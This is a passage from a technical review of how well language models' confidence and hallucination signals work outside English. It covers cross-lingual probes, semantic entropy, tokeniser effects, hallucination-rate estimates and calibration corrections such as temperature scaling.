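Kyriakou and colleagues conclude that discrimination falls with linguistic distance. The average shortfall does rise from Spanish to Japanese, but the trend is loose. Most of the Japanese shortfall comes from Qwen3 on MKQA, where the French-trained probe scored 0.64 and a Japanese-trained one 0.87. In the other three tests, the average shortfall in Japanese was about 0.04, the same as in English. When the researchers repeated the experiment using each of the six languages as the source, probes again transferred best between related languages with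 the same script.

Probes weren't always well calibrated in languages close to the one they were trained on. On MKQA, Llama's French-trained probe had an ECE of 54% in Spanish, the closest language, compared with 12% for a Spanish-trained probe. The French-trained probe's AUROC was only 0.04 lower. Kyriakou and colleagues link calibration errors to differences in the model's accuracy between the two languages, but here accuracy was similar, at 27% in French and 24% in Spanish. A constant offset between the languages' hidden states, which mean shifting removes, would produce this pattern because it changes every score but not their order.

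*CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) found that the answer depends on the model. The researchers trained detectors on English or Arabic answers to the same 772 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The detectors use token probabilities and summaries of how hidden states and attention change from layer to layer, rather than the hidden states themselves.

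| AUROC | English to Arabic | Trained in Arabic | Arabic to English | Trained in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| SILMA-9B | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Aya-23-8B | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.83 |

Detectors transferred between languages with almost no loss in performance for Phi-4-mini but failed completely for SILMA, although SILMA had a strong signal within each language. SILMA and ALLaM are the two models whose developers concentrated on Arabic, and Alansari and colleagues suspect that this leaves the two languages less well aligned inside the model. Six models are too few to establish that. With only 193 test questions, differences of a few points could also be chance. The detectors also used some unlabelled data from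 the target language, because the researchers rescaled each language's features separately.

### Why the studies disagree about transfer

Datta and colleagues' English-trained detectors lost an average of 0.22 AUROC on short questions compared with detectors trained in the target language. Kyriakou and colleagues' English-trained probes lost only about 0.05. Both studies included Llama 3.1 8B, so neither the model nor the source language explains the difference.

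The choice of target languages explains at most part of the weak transfer. Hindi, Bengali and Urdu have less training text than Polish or Japanese, and Kyriakou and colleagues expect transfer to weaken in such languages. But German is close to English and has plenty of training text, and on German questions about countries, the detectors scored 0.57 when trained in English, compared with 0.90 when trained in German.

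Token position doesn't explain much either. Datta and colleagues repeated their tests, averaging over up to ten answer tokens, and transfer remained poor. For the attention version of the detector, AUROC on capitals was 0.67 in German and 0.58 to 0.59 in the other three languages. Kyriakou and colleagues also tried the last token of the question, from which the model produces its first answer token. The French-trained probe was less accurate overall at that position, but on average it fell only 0.02 short of probes trained in the target language.

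The choice of layer is a better candidate. Datta and colleagues used only the final layer because earlier work on detection within a single language had found no gain from other layers. Xiao and colleagues found that transfer weakens in the final layers. Kyriakou and colleagues tested the role of layers by removing three neighbouring layers at a time from their probe. Removing middle layers made the probe worse, and removing some of the late ones made it transfer better. A probe that weighted all layers equally did about as well as one with learned weights, so including the middle layers seems to matter more than how the layers are weighted.

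*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) shows that the choice of layer can matter just as much within one language. Probes trained on simple true and false statements were nearly perfect from the fourth layer on. On negated versions of the same statements, probes from layers 4 to 10 almost always scored false statements above true ones (AUROC near 0), while those from middle layers generalised well. A high score on the training task therefore does not show which layer's probe will transfer.

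Datta and colleagues' exam results suggest the same thing. The English-trained detectors scored 0.09 to 0.33 below the same-language ones on short questions, but only 0.02 to 0.05 below on exam questions. The layer and token position were the same in both. On the exam, the answer starts with A, B, C or D in every language, so the final layer is preparing to output the same few tokens. On the short questions, it is preparing to output a word in another language, often in another script, so a detector tuned to English words would have little signal to use. This isn't a clean test, because the tasks differ in other ways and the Bengali and Hindi detectors' scores had less room to drop on the exam.

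Datta and colleagues give a different illustration in which right and wrong answers are perfectly separable in both English and Urdu, but the sides are swapped. A detector trained on English would then be wrong about nearly every Urdu answer. They didn't test this, and their results don't fit it well. Complete reversal would give an AUROC near 0, but most of theirs were a little above 0.5, which looks more like a detector whose learned pattern is mostly irrelevant in Urdu.

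Researchers have tested the layer explanation, but on other questions and mostly in other languages. The obvious way to settle the matter would be to train a probe on the middle layers with Datta and colleagues' English questions and test it on the Bengali ones, but nobody has done this.

### Does the model use the signal?

A probe has an advantage over the model because researchers train it on thousands of labelled examples. Its success shows that the information can be decoded. Showing that the model fails to use this information requires comparing the probe's results with the model's behaviour.

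Xiao and colleagues asked two Qwen2.5 models questions with false premises, both with and without a hint that the premise might be false.

| Score on false-premise questions | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | Thai | Khmer | Lao |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 30.6% | 36.1% | 19.7% | 19.7% | 8.2% | 0.7% |
| 7B with hint | 41.5% | 45.6% | 44.2% | 32.7% | 11.6% | 2.0% |
| 72B | 58.5% | 60.5% | 61.9% | 55.1% | 33.3% | 31.3% |
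| 72B with hint | 72.1% | 70.8% | 68.0% | 67.4% | 44.9% | 38.1% |

The 7B model scored 8% in Khmer, although even a probe trained on English could tell the two kinds of Khmer question apart 79% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable, because guessing would score 50% for the probe and almost nothing for the model. Still, the hint about the premise more than doubled the model's score in Vietnamese, so the model could often answer properly when given that hint.

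A probe might help less in practice than the hints did. Every question in this test had a false premise, so the hint was always right, whereas a real probe would raise false alarms about sound questions. The hint also hardly helped the smaller model in Lao. The percentages imply that it answered one of 147 questions correctly without the hint and three with it. Its main difficulty in Lao is probably understanding the question or writing the answer.

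In other cases the signal reaches the output. On MKQA in Japanese, the average probability of Qwen3's answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.81, not far below the 0.87 of a probe trained on Japanese. In Spanish and Russian, these probabilities did about as well as the French-trained probe. They ranked the answers well in all three languages but were far too high, with an ECE between 56% and 62%. The percentages Qwen3 stated were just as inflated and ranked the answers less well, with AUROCs from 0.67 to 0.75. Much of the information about which answers are wrong evidently survives to the last step and is then lost or distorted in what the user sees.

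*More Capable, Less Faithful* found that models encode whether a mathematics problem is solvable more clearly in their dominant language, but their answers in that language are no more reliable at reporting it. Qwen3-4B's output was faithful to its internal belief 69% of the time in English and 73% in French and Greek.

The most direct evidence comes from changing a model's hidden states and observing its verdict. *Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters whether each of 1,500 claims was true, in eight languages. In Arabic, the verdicts of Llama 3.2 3B had an AUROC of 0.52, about chance level, but a linear probe on its hidden states reached 0.87.

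Ahmad and colleagues then shifted and rotated the hidden states of each language to line up with English, at up to three layers, while the model was running:

$$h' = (h - \mu_{\text{target}})\,R + \mu_{\text{English}}$$

The researchers fitted the rotation $R$ to 750 translated pairs of claims without using truth labels, although they did use the labels to choose the layers. Rotating and shifting a hidden state can't add information about a particular claim, yet the score for the Arabic verdicts rose to 0.84, close to the model's 0.86 in English. The later layers could evidently use the signal once it was in the orientation they normally receive. When the researchers scrambled the pairs before fitting the rotation, average AUROC outside English fell well below that of the unmodified models, so the improvement depends on matching each claim with its own translation.

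An unrestricted linear map, like the one that worked well for Xiao and colleagues' probes, also made the verdicts worse. The map may help probes but not verdicts because a probe uses only one piece of information from the hidden state, while the model's remaining layers need the rest of it intact.

Llama's Arabic result is an extreme case. Across all eight models, verdicts averaged an AUROC of 0.87 in English and 0.82 in the other languages. Ahmad and colleagues compared verdicts with probes in each language and attributed 0.026 of the gap to a weaker signal outside English and 0.021 to the models using that signal less well. The rotation also failed in some cases. For DeepSeek 67B, it raised the Arabic score only from 0.64 to 0.66.

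These models gave one-word verdicts on claims that someone else had written. Such judgments are easier to study than a model's doubt about its own answers, and they may work differently inside the model. No equivalent experiment has tested whether rotating the hidden states behind an answer like Harbor Beach would make the model decline to give it.

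## How can uncertainty be measured in free-form answers outside English?

Free-text answers have no option letter whose probability can serve as confidence, and one fact can have many wordings. A longer answer can also mix true and false claims, so a single confidence score for the whole answer doesn't show which parts to doubt.

Terranova and colleagues removed the answer options from 500 exam questions in each of their seven languages and put the questions to five instruction-tuned models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.54 for the average probability of the answer's tokens and 0.49 for hedges. When the questions included options, token probabilities had an ECE of about 0.11. Both measures were only slightly better than chance at identifying wrong answers, with AUROCs of 0.55 for token probabilities and 0.56 for hedges.

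Hedges probably do better only because they imply less confidence. If both measures were overconfident throughout, average confidence was about 81% for token probabilities and 74% for hedges, while accuracy was 28% and 25%. Giving every answer a confidence of 28% would have given a Brier score of about 0.2, much better than the 0.49 for token probabilities or the 0.41 for hedges.

Some of the low accuracy may come from the exam itself, which contains questions such as "Which of the following is true for all bases?" that nobody can answer without the options. A Gemini model graded the replies. Its verdicts agreed in 97% of cases across three runs, but automated judges can be consistently wrong in some languages.

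### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how far a model's answers agree in meaning, whatever their wording. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) credits the method to Kuhn and colleagues, who published it in 2023. Researchers sample several answers to one question, typically ten according to *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), and put answers with the same meaning into one group. They then compute the entropy, a measure of how evenly the answers are spread over the groups. If group $C_c$ holds $|C_c|$ of the $k$ answers, then

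$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \log p_c, \qquad p_c = \frac{|C_c|}{k}$$

The grouping usually relies on an entailment model, a small model that judges whether one text follows from another. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) puts two answers in the same group only if the model gives entailment a probability above 50% in both directions. This puts "a town in Texas" and "Mertzon" in separate groups, since the first doesn't imply the second.

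Suppose a user asks for the capital of Irion County, Texas. Of ten sampled answers, seven name Mertzon, two San Angelo and one Big Lake. With natural logarithms,

$$H = -(0.7 \log 0.7 + 0.2 \log 0.2 + 0.1 \log 0.1) \approx 0.80$$

The maximum entropy for ten answers is $\log 10 \approx 2.30$, so the normalised entropy is 0.35. If all ten answers had different wording, matching exact strings would have put each in its own group and given the maximum entropy.

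A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times has an entropy of zero. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Entropy averaged 0.12 for wrong answers and 0.06 for right ones, and the AUROC was only 0.58. Better grouping can't fix this in any language, because the samples don't disagree.

### When one answer looks like three

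Suppose the model gives the same ten answers in a low-resource language that the entailment model handles poorly. The entailment model doesn't detect that seven phrasings of "Mertzon" mean the same thing, and splits them into groups of three, two and two.

| Ten sampled answers | Correct groups | Entropy | Groups after splitting | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven Mertzon, two San Angelo, one Big Lake | 7, 2, 1 | 0.80 | 3, 2, 2, 2, 1 | 1.56 |
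| All ten Mertzon | 10 | 0 | 4, 3, 3 | 1.09 |

The model is no less certain than before, but its measured entropy has nearly doubled. In general, splitting a group that holds a share $p$ of the answers into parts with shares $q_j$ of that group raises the entropy to

$$H' = H + p\Bigl(-\sum_j q_j \log q_j\Bigr)$$

The false uncertainty grows with $p$, so it is largest for the answers the model gives most consistently. In the table, a model that gives the same answer ten times appears less certain when that answer is split across groups than a model that gives three different towns appears when its answers are grouped correctly. A system that abstains above an entropy of 1 would answer both questions in English and neither in the other language. A separate threshold for the language would help only if splitting added about the same amount of entropy to every question, but splitting is more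 likely for some names than for others.

Requiring entailment in both directions makes it more likely that equivalent answers will be split. If errors in the two directions are independent, an entailment model that recognises 95% of true entailments matches about 90% of equivalent pairs, while one that recognises 70% matches only 49%. Missed matches also happen in English. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) found that they inflated entropy particularly on short trivia answers, where similar wording is a poor guide to whether two answers mean the same thing.

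Foreign names are an obvious source of splits. Datta and colleagues show a Hindi answer that gives the capital of Fayette County, Illinois, as वांडलिया, while the reference answer is वंडालिया. Both are attempts to spell "Vandalia". In Bengali, the model wrote কিংসটাউন for Kingstown, while the reference has কিংস্টাউন. Most of the errors they found in their translated questions were also variant spellings, so the reference itself may be the less common spelling. Grammar also adds variation. Alansari and colleagues note that a model's uncertainty may partly reflect complex word forms and the variety of possible phrasings, which limits its use as a sign of error.

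Variant spellings can make semantic entropy look better than it is. A grader that compares strings may mark a correct वांडलिया wrong because the reference answer is spelled differently. If the grouping method also treats the spellings as different answers, the entropy is high and the test counts this as a successfully detected error, even though a user would see a warning on a correct answer.

Datta and colleagues grouped answers with LaBSE rather than an English entailment model. LaBSE is a multilingual model that turns each text into a list of numbers, and answers shared a group if the similarity of their lists exceeded 0.75. The researchers chose this threshold after native speakers had checked groupings. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) also groups answers by the distance between such lists. Grouping by similarity tolerates spelling differences, but it may merge two similar names that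 refer to different towns. Such a merge lowers the entropy and makes the model seem more certain than it is.

Semantic entropy was clearly worse outside English on the questions about capitals. On questions about which country a place is in, its AUROC was 0.77 in English and about 0.7 in the other languages. On questions about official languages, the AUROC hardly differed, at 0.68 in English and 0.66 to 0.69 elsewhere, and with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model it was higher in Urdu (0.75) than in English (0.64). Variant spellings could explain part of this pattern, because the names of countries and languages are more standardised than those of small county seats. They can't explain all of it, since German had the lowest score on the country questions.

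Another option is to link answers by degree instead of sorting them into separate groups. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes Kernel Language Entropy, which links each pair of answers with a strength of 0, 1 or 2, the number of directions in which one answer entails the other. If the entailment model misses one of two directions, the link is weakened but not lost. The model must still work well enough in the language to detect the other direction.

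### How tokenisers change the numbers

A tokeniser cuts text into tokens before a model processes it. Developers build tokenisers mostly from text in well-resourced languages, so a word that is one token in English may be several in Bengali. Datta and colleagues counted tokens per byte and found high ratios in Bengali and Urdu. Their measure understates the difference per letter, because a Bengali letter takes three bytes in the standard encoding and an English letter takes one.

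The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it tends to shrink as the number of tokens grows. The usual correction for length takes the geometric mean:

$$P(s) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i, \qquad P_{\text{norm}}(s) = \Bigl(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\Bigr)^{1/n}$$

The table applies both to an invented name that takes two tokens in English and eight in Bengali.

| | Tokens | Product | Geometric mean |
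|---|---|---|---|
| English, every token 90% | 2 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Bengali, every token 90% | 8 | 0.43 | 0.90 |
| English, first token 50%, the rest 99% | 2 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Bengali, first token 50%, the rest 99% | 8 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

If the doubt is spread evenly over the tokens, the product makes the model look much less sure in Bengali, and the correction removes the difference. But often only the first token of a name is in doubt, and the rest just finish spelling it. Then the products are nearly equal, and the correction makes the Bengali answer look far more certain because it averages one doubtful token with seven easy ones. Neither number can therefore be safely compared across languages. The simple average that Terranova and colleagues used has the same weakness as the geometric mean, and they suggest tokenisation, answer length and common filler words as likely sources of noise.

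The first token alone isn't a neutral measure either. Datta and colleagues found that when the 24-billion-parameter Mistral model answered questions about capitals, the entropy of its first token was 0.33 in English and 1.76 in Urdu. They attribute such differences to the larger and less familiar set of tokens a model must choose from in a low-resource language. But the model also answered 80% of these questions correctly in English and only 29% in Urdu, so much of the extra uncertainty may be justified.

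Semantic entropy can also have these problems. Datta and colleagues weighted each group by the length-corrected probabilities of its answers. Counting the answers instead, as in the formula above, keeps the tokeniser from affecting the weights. The method still requires a lot of computation, since generating ten samples takes ten times as much as generating one, and comparing them in both directions takes up to 90 judgements.

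### Checking one claim at a time

Semantic entropy is of little use for a long answer as a whole, because two biographies of one person will rarely make exactly the same claims. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) applies the method to single claims. It samples 25 answers to the same prompt, and an entailment model classifies each one as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither. The entropy over these three outcomes is the claim's uncertainty score. If 20 samples support a claim, three don't mention it and two contradict it, the entropy is 0.64 out of a possible 1.10.

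If the entailment model is weak in a language, this version can create false confidence, whereas comparing whole answers with a weak model creates false doubt. A model that can't detect support or contradiction will return "neither" for all 25 samples. They then fall in one group and the entropy is zero, so the claim looks certain. The same happens to an invented detail that none of the other samples mentions. Using the share of samples that support the claim would avoid this error, but a weak entailment model would then make true claims look doubtful.

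Translating the answer into English before checking it also avoids relying on a weak comparison model. Shafayat, Kim and colleagues (2024) did this in *Multi-FAct* to measure accuracy. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write biographies of national leaders in nine languages, translated them into English with GPT-3.5, split them into single facts and checked each fact against English Wikipedia. To test the translation step, they took English biographies that people had already fact-checked, translated them into the other eight languages and ran them through the same process. The scores were on average within four percentage points of the human fact-checkers' scores in every language, including Swahili and Bengali.

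That test used GPT-4's translations of good English text. A model's own Swahili may be clumsier and harder to translate, so translating it could add more errors in practice. The score also measures only the share of facts that are correct, so a user can learn different amounts from answers with similar scores. English biographies contained more correct facts than those in other languages with similar scores.

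English Wikipedia often has no article on a local politician, and articles in other languages can be short. When Shafayat and colleagues used non-English Wikipedia articles as the reference, the scores were less accurate, and the error was larger for shorter articles. A true fact that a short article omits counts as unsupported, so a model would seem to make more false claims in a language with short articles, even if its answers were equally good.

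### Estimated hallucination rates in 30 languages

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, by Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, estimates the share of false tokens in long answers from 11 open-weight models with up to 9 billion parameters. GPT-4 wrote 51,133 questions from Wikipedia articles in 30 languages, and the models answered without seeing the articles. The researchers then used a detector to compare each answer with its article and flag apparently false tokens. They had trained the detector on about 30,000 English examples, machine-translated into every language.

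Such a detector makes mistakes, so the share of flagged tokens is not the hallucination rate. Precision $P$ is the share of flagged tokens that are really false, and recall $R$ is the share of false tokens that the detector flags. If it flags $H$ of $N$ tokens, then $P \cdot H$ of them are truly false. These are only a share $R$ of all the false tokens, which gives

$$\text{rate} = \frac{P \cdot H}{R \cdot N}$$

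For example, suppose the detector flags 1,000 of 10,000 tokens, with 80% precision and 50% recall. Then it has correctly flagged 800 false tokens and missed another 800, so the estimated rate of false tokens is 16%.

The estimated rates did not correlate with a language's share of Common Crawl or the size of its Wikipedia. Sindhi, with about 18,000 Wikipedia articles, had the lowest rate at 5.8%, and Hebrew had the highest at 16.8%. Models wrote longer answers in languages they handle better, and those answers contained more false tokens in total but not a higher share.

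Much of the gap between Hebrew and Sindhi comes from the correction. The detector's recall was 33% in Hebrew and 69% in Sindhi, with similar precision. Undoing the correction gives flagged shares of roughly 6.7% for Hebrew and 4.9% for Sindhi. The Hebrew rate is high mainly because the detector missed two-thirds of the errors in the Hebrew test set, and the estimate assumes that it missed the same share in the models' real answers.

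That assumption is hard to verify. The researchers measured precision and recall on answers to which GPT-4 had deliberately added errors. In five languages, people also labelled the errors in these answers, and the rates based on their labels correlated well with the original rates ($r = 0.83$). But both sets of rates start from the same flagged tokens and differ only in the factor $P/R$, so some of the agreement is due to the way they are calculated. Using human labels still lowered Llama's German rate from 11.5% to 8.7% and raised its Arabic rate from 9.2% to 10.2%.

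Precision also depends on how common errors are. Suppose a detector catches 75% of false tokens and wrongly flags 2% of true ones. Its precision is 94% on a test where 30% of tokens are false, but 66% on answers where 5% are false. Using the test's precision to estimate the error rate in those answers gives 7.1% instead of 5%. The test answers averaged nearly four labelled errors each in the five languages with human labels, so the published rates may be too high. Any overestimate could also differ between languages.

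The lack of a correlation is therefore weak evidence that resource level doesn't matter. The study also left out languages such as Amharic, Hausa and Tamil, because GPT-4 wrote them too poorly to produce test data. Each language's questions came from its own Wikipedia, so the topics differed between languages.

Islam and colleagues also found that models which officially support more languages hallucinated more ($r = 0.88$, $p = 0.049$). Gemma, which had the lowest rates, officially supports only English, while EuroLLM supports 35 languages. This correlation and p-value imply only five data points, and the model families differ in much besides language coverage, so the result doesn't show that adding languages to a model makes it less truthful. Across all the models, the gap between small and large ones grew with the number of supported languages, which would fit small models lacking capacity.

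### Higher rates in Danish and Icelandic

Thoresen and Smart (2026) reached a different result in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*. They gave five models a Wikipedia article and a question whose answer appears word for word in it, then used a small classifier for each language to flag unsupported tokens. This tests faithfulness, which is whether an answer agrees with a text the model has just read. The table shows the share of answers with at least one flagged token and, in brackets, the share of all tokens flagged.

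| Model | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7% (3%) | 17% (9%) | 52% (17%) | 60% (36%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 2% (1%) | 4% (3%) | 12% (8%) | 26% (17%) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3% (2%) | 6% (5%) | 13% (8%) | 27% (20%) |
| Cogito 32B | 1% (1%) | 6% (5%) | 9% (7%) | 18% (18%) |
| Cogito 70B | 3% (2%) | 6% (5%) | 8% (7%) | 19% (15%) |

Every model had its highest rate in Icelandic and its lowest in English. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because German is the only language they share, and four languages are too few to establish a correlation with resource level.

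The tasks could also produce opposite patterns. To answer from an Icelandic article, a model must understand Icelandic and give a specific answer, so weak language skills lead directly to errors. When it answers an open question from memory, it can choose what to include. A model with poor Sindhi may write a short, vague or repetitive reply that gives the user little information but lowers the hallucination rate because it contains few false tokens. Islam and colleagues checked 60 of Aya's German and Arabic replies and found that 10% repeated words or sentences and 5% were versions of "I don't know".

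The detectors differ as well. Thoresen and Smart report flagged tokens without correcting for precision or recall, and they warn that false alarms may inflate the rates in lower-resource languages. In English, the classifier flagged only 1% of the tokens in Qwen3-14B's answers, so it can't have wrongly flagged much more than 1% of the correct ones. In Icelandic, the lowest figure is 15%, so the false-alarm rate could be much higher. If 5% of tokens were false in both languages and the classifier caught 80% of them, raising its false-alarm rate from 1% to 10% would raise the flagged share from 5% to 13.5%.

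Thoresen and Smart also suspect tokenisation, because the same sentence has more tokens in Icelandic and so more chances for a false alarm. More tokens raise the chance that an answer contains at least one flagged token, though they don't change the share of tokens flagged if true and false words split equally. With a 1% false-alarm rate per token, the chance of at least one false alarm is 10% in a 10-token answer and 26% in a 30-token answer. For the larger models, though, the share of Icelandic tokens flagged is close to the share of Icelandic answers flagged. The classifier must therefore have flagged most of each suspect answer, so false alarms on single tokens can't explain much of the gap. The models may misread Icelandic more often, or the classifier may reject whole answers that are correct. People would have to label a sample of the Icelandic answers to tell which.

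## Can confidence be corrected without labelled data in the target language?

Developers can correct a model's confidence after training by comparing it with accuracy on questions whose answers they know, then adjusting the scores to match. They have plenty of such questions in English but few in Yoruba. A correction fitted in English helps in another language only if the model's confidence is wrong in much the same way in both languages, which is not true of some models.

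### Temperature scaling

The most common correction is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues tested on neural networks in 2017. It divides the model's raw score for each option, $z_k$, by a single number $T$ before turning the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 evens out the probabilities and lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. The developer picks the $T$ that maximizes the probability of the correct answers in a labelled set. The top option stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

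With only two options, the formula amounts to dividing the log-odds of the confidence $c$ by $T$:

$$\log\frac{c'}{1-c'} = \frac{1}{T}\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Suppose a model is 90% confident in its English answers but right only 75% of the time. A temperature of 2 corrects this by taking the square root of the odds, which turns 9 to 1 (90%) into 3 to 1 (75%). In Hindi, the same model is 70% confident and right 80% of the time. Applying the English temperature lowers its Hindi confidence to about 60%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 10 points to 20. The correct temperature for Hindi is about 0.6.

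In a two-way choice, temperature also can't improve the ranking of answers. It changes the confidences but keeps their order, so the AUROC stays the same. With more options, the order can change. For example, if one answer has 73% with a single alternative at 27%, and another has 71% with three alternatives just under 10% each, a temperature of 0.5 raises the first to 88% and the second to 95%. Such changes depend on how the remaining probability is spread, and they don't necessarily favour right answers.

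Zhou and colleagues fitted a single temperature to labelled questions from all their languages together. Aya was overconfident in every language, and the shared temperature cut its average ECE on the MMMLU exam from 24.4% to 15.4%. LLaMA3 was close to calibrated in English but underconfident in most other languages. Even with labels from every language, the shared temperature raised its ECE slightly, from 22.4% to 23.4%.

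A shared temperature can also overcorrect when a model is overconfident in both languages. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 open-weight "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.4 points in English and by more in the other 13 languages, yet reusing the English temperature left the models 2.1 points underconfident. One possible reason is that a temperature above 1 lowers moderate confidence more than very high confidence. For example, at $T = 2$, 99% becomes 91%, but 80% becomes 67%. Average confidence therefore falls more in a language with more moderate scores. Fitting a temperature for each language on 500 labelled questions lowered the average ECE from 4.1% to 2.9%.

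### Correcting for lower accuracy

If a model is well calibrated in English but gets fewer answers right in Swahili, its Swahili confidence should be lower. A developer who knows both accuracies can work out by how much. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are right, and let $f(s \mid \text{right})$ and $f(s \mid \text{wrong})$ describe how often right and wrong answers receive the score $s$. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer with score $s$ is right are

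$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid s)}{P(\text{wrong} \mid s)} = \frac{f(s \mid \text{right})}{f(s \mid \text{wrong})} \cdot \frac{a}{1-a}$$

Now assume that right answers receive the same spread of scores in both languages, and that wrong answers do too. The first factor is then identical in the two languages and only the second changes. Taking logarithms gives the correction from a source language to a target language:

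$$\log\frac{c'}{1-c'} = \log\frac{c}{1-c} + \log\frac{a_{\text{target}}}{1-a_{\text{target}}} - \log\frac{a_{\text{source}}}{1-a_{\text{source}}}$$

Suppose a model answers 18% of a set of hard questions correctly in English and 12% in Swahili. The last two terms come to about $-0.48$, so a confidence of 0.50 becomes 0.38 and a confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.85. The correction adds the same amount to the log-odds of every answer in a language, so it doesn't change their ranking.

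The correction works perfectly for the hypothetical model that is always 80% confident in both languages. Calibrating it in English lowers its confidence from 80% to 76%, and the correction then lowers that to 45%, its accuracy in Swahili.

Whether the correction works for real models depends on the assumption about the spread of scores, which implies that AUROC is equal in both languages. Du and colleagues' decision models come fairly close, with an average AUROC of 0.89 in English and 0.87 in other languages, but LLaMA3 does not. Zhou and colleagues found that its average confidence in right answers on MMMLU was 68% in English and 34% in Swahili.

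The correction would make LLaMA3 even more underconfident in Japanese, even if the developer knew the model's exact accuracy in that language. Because that accuracy was lower than in English, the formula would cut a confidence of 24%, the Japanese average, to 13%.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

The developer must also estimate the target accuracy. One way uses only the model's average confidence on unlabelled questions. If right answers average a confidence of $r$ in English and wrong ones $w$, and these averages are the same in the target language, then the overall average there, $\bar{c}$, reveals the mix of right and wrong answers:

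$$a_{\text{target}} = \frac{\bar{c} - w}{r - w}$$

For LLaMA3, $r$ is 68.0% and $w$ is 44.2%. Its average confidence in Portuguese is 47.1%, which gives an estimated accuracy of 12%, but its true accuracy is 50%. In Swahili, the estimate is $-53\%$, which is impossible, so the developer can at least tell without labels that the assumption has failed.

Using average confidence as an estimate of accuracy is simpler but also biased. Across Du and colleagues' models, accuracy on parallel questions fell by an average of 3.5 points outside English, while confidence fell by only 1.8 points, so this estimate would have missed about half the drop.

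Another option is to machine-translate labelled English questions and measure accuracy on the translations. The English labels can be reused, but the translations may be too easy. Du and colleagues compared human translations with a language model's, and the decision models scored higher on the language model's version in all 23 combinations of test and language. On XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, they averaged 91.2% in English, 81.2% on human translations and 87.1% on the language model's. If the human translations are the better guide to real use, a confidence of 90% should become 79%, but the machine-translated test would lower it only to 85%. Du and colleagues suggest that a language model's translations stay closer to the English wording. Google Translate lowered scores in Hupkes and Bogoychev's comparison, so the direction of the error depends on the translator.

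A small labelled sample avoids these biases but gives an imprecise estimate of accuracy. With 100 Swahili questions and a true accuracy of 12%, the estimate will usually be between 6% and 18%, so the corrected value of a 0.50 confidence could be anywhere from 0.23 to 0.50. With 500 questions, that range narrows to about 0.31 to 0.44.

### English labels, target-language labels and translations

Temperature scaling fitted on English works better for the older encoders, XLM-R and mBERT, than LLaMA3's results would suggest. Ahuja and colleagues compared temperatures fitted on English questions with temperatures fitted in each target language. They also trained the models further on labelled examples in the target language. They used at most 2,500 examples per language, and only 100 for XCOPA, the test of cause and effect.

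| Average ECE outside English | Uncorrected | English temperature | Target-language temperature | Further training in the target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R, XNLI | 13.3% | 6.7% | 5.4% | 7.7% |
| mBERT, XNLI | 12.3% | 6.3% | 4.8% | 3.1% |
| XLM-R, XCOPA | 20.1% | 16.0% | 16.0% | 8.9% |
| mBERT, XCOPA | 23.5% | 20.0% | 20.1% | 3.8% |

On XNLI, the English temperature gave about four-fifths of the improvement that target-language labels did, as one would expect if the models were overconfident in every language. On XCOPA, neither temperature helped much, so missing labels weren't the main obstacle. Further training lowered ECE there but also lowered accuracy, probably because 100 examples are too few to adjust a whole network. Label smoothing, which changes the English training, did better than temperature on XCOPA.

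Yang and colleagues found that the variety of languages mattered more than the number of labels. They fitted one temperature on 10,600 English questions and another on 3,000 questions in seven languages, then tested both on the 12 languages of XQuAD, where the answer is in a passage. For mBERT, average ECE fell from 16.4% to 6.3% with the English temperature and to 5.9% with the seven-language one. For mBART, which writes its answers, it fell from 22.6% to 15.1% and 10.2% respectively. The seven-language temperature also helped in languages outside the seven, such as Swahili and Korean. Labels in a few other languages may therefore reasonably substitute for labels in the target language, provided the model's confidence errs in the same direction in all of them.

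Machine-translated training data is even easier to obtain. Yang and colleagues took 9,929 English questions and added translations into Arabic, German, Spanish, Hindi and Vietnamese. They also trained models on an equally large English-only set, and on a mixed set in which each language had different questions, to separate the effect of more languages from that of more data.

| Average ECE on XQuAD | mBERT | XLM-R | mT5 | mBART |
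|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,929 English questions | 17.8% | 13.3% | 24.1% | 33.0% |
| 59,574 English questions | 12.2% | 11.8% | 23.3% | 35.8% |
| 9,929 questions, each in six languages | 5.6% | 5.2% | 22.4% | 32.4% |
| 59,574 different questions across six languages | 5.6% | 7.0% | 21.0% | 29.9% |

Calibration also improved in languages without translations, such as Russian and Turkish. Yang and colleagues report an overall improvement of almost 75%, but the largest improvement in these averages is 69%, for mBERT. Calibration improved by at most 13% for mT5 and 9% for mBART, which write their answers as chatbots do. mBERT was also worse calibrated in English with the mixed data than with the large English set, with an ECE of 10.5% instead of 3.7%.

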